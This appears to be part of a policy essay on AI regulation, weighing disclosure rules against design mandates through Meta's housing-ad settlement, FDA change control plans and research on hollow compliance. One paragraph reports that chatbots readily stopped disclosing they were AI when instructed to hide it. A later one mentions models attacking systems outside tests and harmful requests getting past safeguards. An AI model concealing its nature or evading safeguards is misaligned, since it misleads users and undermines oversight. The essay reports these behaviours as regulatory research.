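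AI disclosures would be hard to verify even under a better-designed law. Legislators like to compare them with nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues note that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) randomly sampled food in 1994, 48% of the products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random sampling. Disclosures about training data are harder to check than nutrition labels, because a laboratory can measure vitamins but nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's training data by asking it questions.

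Some disclosures have to be built into the product. A chatbot can dependably tell people that it is an AI only if its developer has designed it to. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested this in text and other media, using single questions in English. Most systems usually identified themselves as AI under ordinary conditions, but they were unreliable in some common uses and stopped doing so easily when instructed to hide it. A law requiring this kind of disclosure is in effect a design rule, and officials can check compliance by asking the chatbot whether it is an AI.

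### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department combined disclosure with a required change to an algorithm. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta's software then decides which of those people see it. Journalists, academics and civil rights groups had found that the software could favour one race or sex even when the advertiser did not. The government sued under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the software relied partly on protected characteristics.

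According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the settlement included a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act. Meta took in that much roughly every 30 seconds that year, on revenue of about $117 billion. The other terms were far more demanding. Meta had to stop using one advertising tool for housing and build a new system to bring the audience that saw each housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it.

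The parties agreed on a formula for the gap, which they called variance. It compares each sex or racial group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the times Meta showed the ad. The audience shares are weighted by how many ads of any kind those people had recently seen. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares. If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women after weighting, but men account for 40% of the showings and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

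When the system detects that an ad is reaching too few people in one group, it adjusts the advertiser's bids in the automatic auctions that decide which ad each person sees. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for how many housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. The consulting firm Guidehouse, an outside reviewer, would check Meta's figures every four months, and a court would oversee the arrangement until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024, for ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

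| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the department's consent. The firm tested Meta's method on artificial data, then recalculated the real results from totals Meta supplied. Its answers matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but not that the totals were right.

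Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They bought the same ad twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad to switch the system on, and repeated this for 36 pairs. The ads were not really for housing, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 pairs. The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average results with the system on. This makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it may be, but the large difference between the two copies is still good evidence that it changed who saw the ads.

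Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. Imana and colleagues tested this with an ad for a hair product that Meta's software tended to show to Black women. Without the system, Black users made up 60–65% of the audience. With the housing label, this fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible share, but with a job or credit label it was still 55–60%. This part of the study used one ad and three audiences for each label, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the same company, using similar technology, changed the audience much less where it had no binding target.

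The housing targets also have faults. They count how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If the eligible audience were evenly split between men and women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. The targets also give every ad above the minimum size equal weight. Using data on nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could leave out 79% of all showings by exempting the largest 19% of ads, which the 10% target for race would allow. They did not find that Meta had done this, but Guidehouse's reports would not show it if Meta had.

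On average, Meta's fairness system also cut the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six detailed comparisons, fewer people in both groups saw the ad. When Imana and colleagues split an advertiser's budget between demographic groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so much of the loss was avoidable. A target for total reach would have given Meta a reason to find a better method.

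The settlement changed the product in the direction the government wanted. No one has yet shown that an AI law requiring only disclosure has done the same. But the court's oversight was due to end in June 2026, and if Meta has since relaxed the system, the public may have to learn about it from outsiders who buy test ads. Larger settlements now also include design changes. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reported in August that Meta had agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and overhaul Facebook and Instagram.

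### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A fixed target suits an ad system that does one job, but a manufacturer of medical AI may want to retrain its software every few months, and a full review of each version would take too long. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to sell a device. The agency's final guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's summary, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

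Suppose a program marks possible strokes on brain scans. The manufacturer's plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the previous version. Once the FDA has approved the device and the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that meets these terms. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a change covered by the plan needs no new application, but other changes may. The manufacturer would have to return to the FDA if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

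As with a frontier developer's safety framework, the company writes the plan and probably knows best what belongs in it. But the FDA can reject a weak plan before the product goes on sale, whereas California can only collect a weak framework. Rost adds that the FDA can later require new labelling or withdraw its authorisation, and that it keeps a public database of reports about harm from devices.

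There is little evidence yet on how well these plans work, and nothing comparable to the paired tests of Meta's ads. The plans also suit narrow devices much better than general-purpose models. Rost notes that most authorised AI devices do one narrow task that reviewers can still assess, and that none used generative AI. The maker of a stroke detector can list the changes it expects to make, but the developer of a general-purpose model often discovers what a new version can do only after training it. The regulator could approve the tests for such a model in advance and leave the list of changes open.

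### What separates success from failure

Five conditions account for most of the difference between these cases.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company has to measure the problem | Meta's housing ads | Internal use of models under SB 53 |
| Outsiders can check the measurement | Face analysis in 2018 | Factories' estimates of toxic releases |
| Someone who sees a bad result can make it costly | Gujarat's polluters, once the regulator received accurate reports | Notices to job applicants |
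| Repairing the product is cheaper than evading the rule | Trans fats | Sesame |
| Someone other than the company sets the standard | Approved changes to medical devices | Frontier developers' safety frameworks |

Disclosure can succeed without all five conditions. Trans fat labels worked before anyone set a standard, because replacing the fats was cheap and shoppers could switch brands. The conditions matter more when the people a product harms are not the ones who buy it. In the earlier example, the hospital buys the ranking software, and it may accept software that is unfair to applicants if it saves recruiters time. Publicity might embarrass the hospital, but a numerical target would be more dependable.

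The target would need careful wording, as Meta's settlement showed. The software selected 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women for interview, an impact ratio of 0.75. If a law required 0.8, the hospital could comply by interviewing 187 men and the same 150 women. Thirteen men would lose an interview and no woman would gain one. If the law also stopped the hospital from reducing its total of 350 interviews, it would have to interview about 194 men and 156 women, six more women than before. The law would also have to make the hospital record applicants' sex and let officials inspect those records. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the hospital had interviewed more women or only fewer men.

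Frontier models are harder to fit into this scheme because nobody can reliably estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Legislators can still require developers to measure things that can be counted, such as how often a model attacks systems outside its test or how many harmful requests get past its safeguards. An outside body would choose the tests, and developers would have to run them before using a model internally and report every result. This would remove the excuse for silence in Dye's model, which is that a company may have no evidence. Testing and reporting alone would not make developers fix a model that did badly. Somebody with authority over them must also decide in advance which results are too poor to allow the model's use.

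## Whether the tools protect the authority of existing institutions

Legislators and judges have the power to set limits on AI systems, but they have mostly asked for documents instead, possibly because documents are easier for them to assess. A judge cannot read a model's weights and tell whether it treats job applicants fairly, but she can tell whether a witness has contradicted himself, and a regulator can tell whether a report arrived on time.

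The strongest form of the charge is that disclosure, evidence production and attestation represent a technical system through notices, testimony and signed reports because agencies, courts and compliance staff already know how to judge those. On this view, agencies and courts keep their role in overseeing a technology that few of their staff understand, while compliance staff and auditors get more work. Companies answer questions about their systems but still decide how to build them. Even if nobody intends it, this arrangement could last for years without making any system safer.

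*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors who visited a hospital or a university could not judge its surgery or teaching, so they examined its procedures for monitoring that work. Power argued that organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Some produced records that had little to do with their real work, and others rearranged the work around what auditors could count. The audits that Illinois will require of frontier developers also examine internal controls.

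Power was interpreting a trend and did not measure what audits achieved. Audits can be more than a ritual. In Gujarat, auditors measured chimney emissions instead of reading the factories' procedures, and pollution fell once the auditors had reason to report their readings honestly.

### How a company's policy becomes proof of compliance

The most detailed account of this process comes from employment law. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman asked why so much inequality at work remained fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Her answer was that employers had gradually shaped what the law meant, a process she called legal endogeneity. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law’s False Promise*, summarises its six stages:

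1. The law is vague, or it rewards procedure. The Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by employers without defining it. In 1998 the Supreme Court added a defence to some harassment claims. It protects an employer that took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment if the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures.
2. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret the law for their employer. They tend to define the task as avoiding lawsuits.
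3. Employers create policies, training courses, diversity offices and complaint procedures. These spread as professionals exchange ideas, whether or not they work.
4. Managers take over the daily application of the law. An employee who suffers discrimination complains to a company officer, and other company staff decide whether she is right.
5. Employers use the procedures to resist claims. Some employees give up, and the remaining disputes are about the procedures more than about discrimination.
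6. Judges accept the procedures as evidence. At first they only mention them. Later they treat them as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, and eventually some treat their existence as enough to show that it did not.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives an example of the last stage. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. Her employer's policy required her to report harassment to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

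AI law has already gone through the early stages. SB 53 lists ten subjects for a safety framework but sets no standards for them. Company staff write the framework and also interpret it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Much of that dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's document, and little was about the model's safety.

Judges have had few chances to reach the last stage, deference, in cases about AI. The EU's AI Act includes a mild form of deference, because it presumes that a company complies if it follows officially recognised technical standards. This is less worrying than deference to a company's own policy, because the European Commission has to accept the standards first.

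### Evidence from 1,024 court opinions

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read every opinion and looked for 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. They recorded deference when a judge treated one of these as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, and either did not ask whether it worked or disregarded strong evidence that it didn't. A judge who made even a minimal check did not count as deferring, so the results probably understate how much judges deferred.

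Deference became more common over the period. Krieger and colleagues, using the same sample, found it in 20–30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions. A claim about why a model ranked one applicant below another also concerns something nobody can observe directly.

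Krieger and colleagues found that employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the sample. For each policy or procedure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, after controlling for the judge's politics, the type of claim and other differences. This is equivalent to a drop from a 43% chance of winning to about 20%. The drop was almost as large as when a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate. Liberal judges normally ruled for employees more often than conservative judges, but this difference disappeared as judges deferred to more procedures.

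These figures do not prove that deference caused employees to lose. A judge may decide for the employer on other grounds and then cite its policies to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they point out that the pattern remains when they compare opinions by the same judge, and in rulings where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Neither point rules out that the employees in these cases also had weaker evidence. Whatever the reason for the rulings, other employers can learn from them that an untested policy may protect them in court.

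Some policies did help. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that agreements with the US government, in which employers accepted goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities, increased their numbers in management, whereas diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Working Law* left open when compliance structures might be effective, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of the book, proposes the question for future research. The research on hiring goals partly answers it by indicating that a structure works better when it includes a measurable target and an outsider holds the company to it, both of which Meta's housing settlement had.

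### Google's privacy assessment

Waldman found the same stages in privacy law. Privacy lawyers and managers interviewed at two industry conferences knew that European law is about risks to the public, but some said company programmes often concentrated on fines, lawsuits and bad publicity instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, brought only about ten privacy cases a year, so companies could establish their own reading of the rules long before anyone challenged it.

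The best example is Google, which settled with the FTC in 2011 over its social network Buzz and had to run a privacy programme that outsiders would assess. The first assessment concluded that Google's controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy. Waldman found that the public version cited Google's own answers and statements as the evidence for this. Readers cannot tell whether the redacted parts contain more.

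During the six months to April 2012, the period the assessment covered, an outside researcher revealed that Google had been tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the Buzz settlement. The assessment had protected users poorly, but the settlement that required it also let the FTC penalise Google once the researcher had found the problem.

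Hollow compliance can also mislead the public. Waldman cites surveys in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share their information, although the policy may say it does. Waldman (2022) later argued that people have come to see individual rights and internal company procedures as the normal form of privacy law. If so, voters may not think to ask for anything else, such as a ban on collecting certain data.

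This research relies on a few interviews and selected examples, so it is better evidence of how compliance becomes hollow than of how often it does. Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers, and thinks privacy law can still change course.

### What impact assessments can achieve

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a related tool, the algorithmic impact assessment. It requires developers to consider the harms a system might cause before they deploy it, and to document their decisions and tests. Legislators want these assessments to improve designs early and to create records that help them make better policy later.

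Selbst expects the effect on designs to be limited in the short term. Only the developer has the necessary information, so it decides what to examine, and it will tend to do so in ways that avoid liability and protect its profits. The records can be useful even if many companies comply badly. If twenty suppliers of hiring software had to explain how they chose their training data and only eight did so candidly, a regulator could still learn enough from those eight to write a better rule for all twenty.

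The regulator would learn much less if the form did not ask for reasons. Canada's federal assessment is largely a multiple-choice questionnaire about, for example, whether a system uses personal information and who controls the data. The answers show what an agency did but not which alternatives it rejected.

US environmental law shows how a duty to assess harm can become separated from the goal of preventing it. Since 1970, federal law has set ambitious goals for protecting nature and required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. In 1980 the Supreme Court treated the agencies' duties under this law as essentially procedural, so an agency that has properly considered the damage a project would cause may still go ahead with the project.

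### Why courts and agencies should keep their authority

If the tools do protect the authority of courts and agencies, that may be a good thing. A court can overturn a decision and force a company to open its files and compensate the people it harmed. A company's engineers may understand its software far better than any judge, but a rejected applicant has no right to appeal to them. Appeals also need records, as the Idaho case over care budgets showed.

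NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) argues that more information about AI systems, and better evaluations of them, would help regulators of all kinds enforce existing laws. But it also quotes a Brookings Institution analysis of what many agencies lack, including the power to make companies keep their data, code and models and to demand them, the skill to audit them, and the authority to write rules. An agency with none of these can do little with a troubling report except publish it or pass it to someone else.

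Officials who set rules for product design can also make mistakes that last for decades. From 1975, California required the foam in furniture to resist a small open flame. Manufacturers commonly complied by adding flame-retardant chemicals, some of which turned out to be harmful, and the state did not replace the test until 2013. A rule about how to build an AI model could become outdated in months. This is a good reason to make design rules easy to revise, but a weaker reason to have none, because a dangerous system that stays in use while its developer files reports can also cause irreversible damage.

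### Four tests

As a general statement, the charge is impossible to disprove. If an agency asks for records, a critic can say that it is protecting its role, and if it orders a redesign, that it is expanding its role. Four narrower questions have answers that people can check:

- Who writes the criteria?
- Can the overseer reject a filing that meets every formal requirement, because the system it describes is unacceptable?
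- Is it costly to refuse to cooperate?
- Has anyone altered or withdrawn a system as a result?

If a law only preserved everyone's existing role, companies would write the criteria and officials would have to accept any complete filing. Companies could refuse to comply with little consequence, and no AI system would change.

| Test | SB 53 | Local Law 144 | US discovery | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
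| Who writes the criteria? | The developer, on subjects the state lists | The city chooses the measure but sets no minimum | Legislatures and courts | The developer writes the framework that the auditor applies |
| Can the overseer reject a compliant filing? | No | No | Yes, a company can produce everything and still lose | No, the auditor reports only on compliance |
| Is refusal costly? | Up to $1 million per violation, with no penalty announced | Up to $1,500 per violation per day, with weak enforcement until 2026 | It can be, but judges often excuse it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
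| Has any system changed? | None clearly because of the law | One employer said it avoided automated tools for jobs in the city | Yes, Idaho had to redesign its formula | Too early, as the duty begins in 2028 |

SB 53 most closely fits the charge that these tools protect the authority of existing institutions. OpenAI's pause in some of its work on Astra might count as a change, but the company was following a framework it had published before the law took effect. New York did better at setting criteria because it chose the measure itself, and outsiders can compare the results. However, employers still decide for themselves whether New York's law covers them.

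Discovery protects the authority of existing institutions best, which is surprising because Edelman's theory predicts that judges will end up deferring to organizations. In a lawsuit, the standard comes from discrimination law, a contract or the Constitution, and the defendant cannot change it on its own. But this advantage depends on claimants getting the evidence. Cen and colleagues found that courts refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code in 21 of 24 proceedings. Elsewhere, the clearest successes were against public bodies. The judge in the Workday case accepted the company's doubtful statement that it had no data from bias tests, which resembles the deference that Krieger and colleagues measured.

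### Authority kept and authority given away

The charge that these tools protect the authority of existing institutions combines two situations that need different remedies. In one, the state keeps its authority but uses it timidly. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did this in *Loomis* by requiring a warning about COMPAS scores instead of access to the method behind them. Canada's agencies make the decisions and also write the register entries about them. Das and colleagues say this could offer "visibility without contestability".

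In the other situation, the state gives authority away. SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Illinois officials will depend on private auditors who see more of a company's records than the officials do. Companies can also gain authority without a legislature granting it, as in the "privatization of proof" that Cen and colleagues describe. Under these arrangements, officials keep the right to receive a document but lose much of their say over the system it describes, so it would be misleading to say that the state's authority is protected.

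If the state has kept its authority, judges and officials can start using it without a new law. Krieger and colleagues urge judges to examine whether a company's procedures work before drawing any conclusion from them. A judge could do the same with a safety framework or a bias audit by asking who chose the test, whether anyone outside the company had repeated it, and what the company did after a bad result.

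More careful officials would make little difference where the law has given away their authority. California could triple the staff who read safety frameworks and still have no power to reject one. To change that, the legislature would have to set minimum results or let an official refuse a filing, as the FDA can with medical devices.

California's proposed ASSURE Act would go further by giving officials an emergency power to suspend a model. That power needs its own limits, so the law should require officials to publish their reasons and should give the developer a quick appeal.
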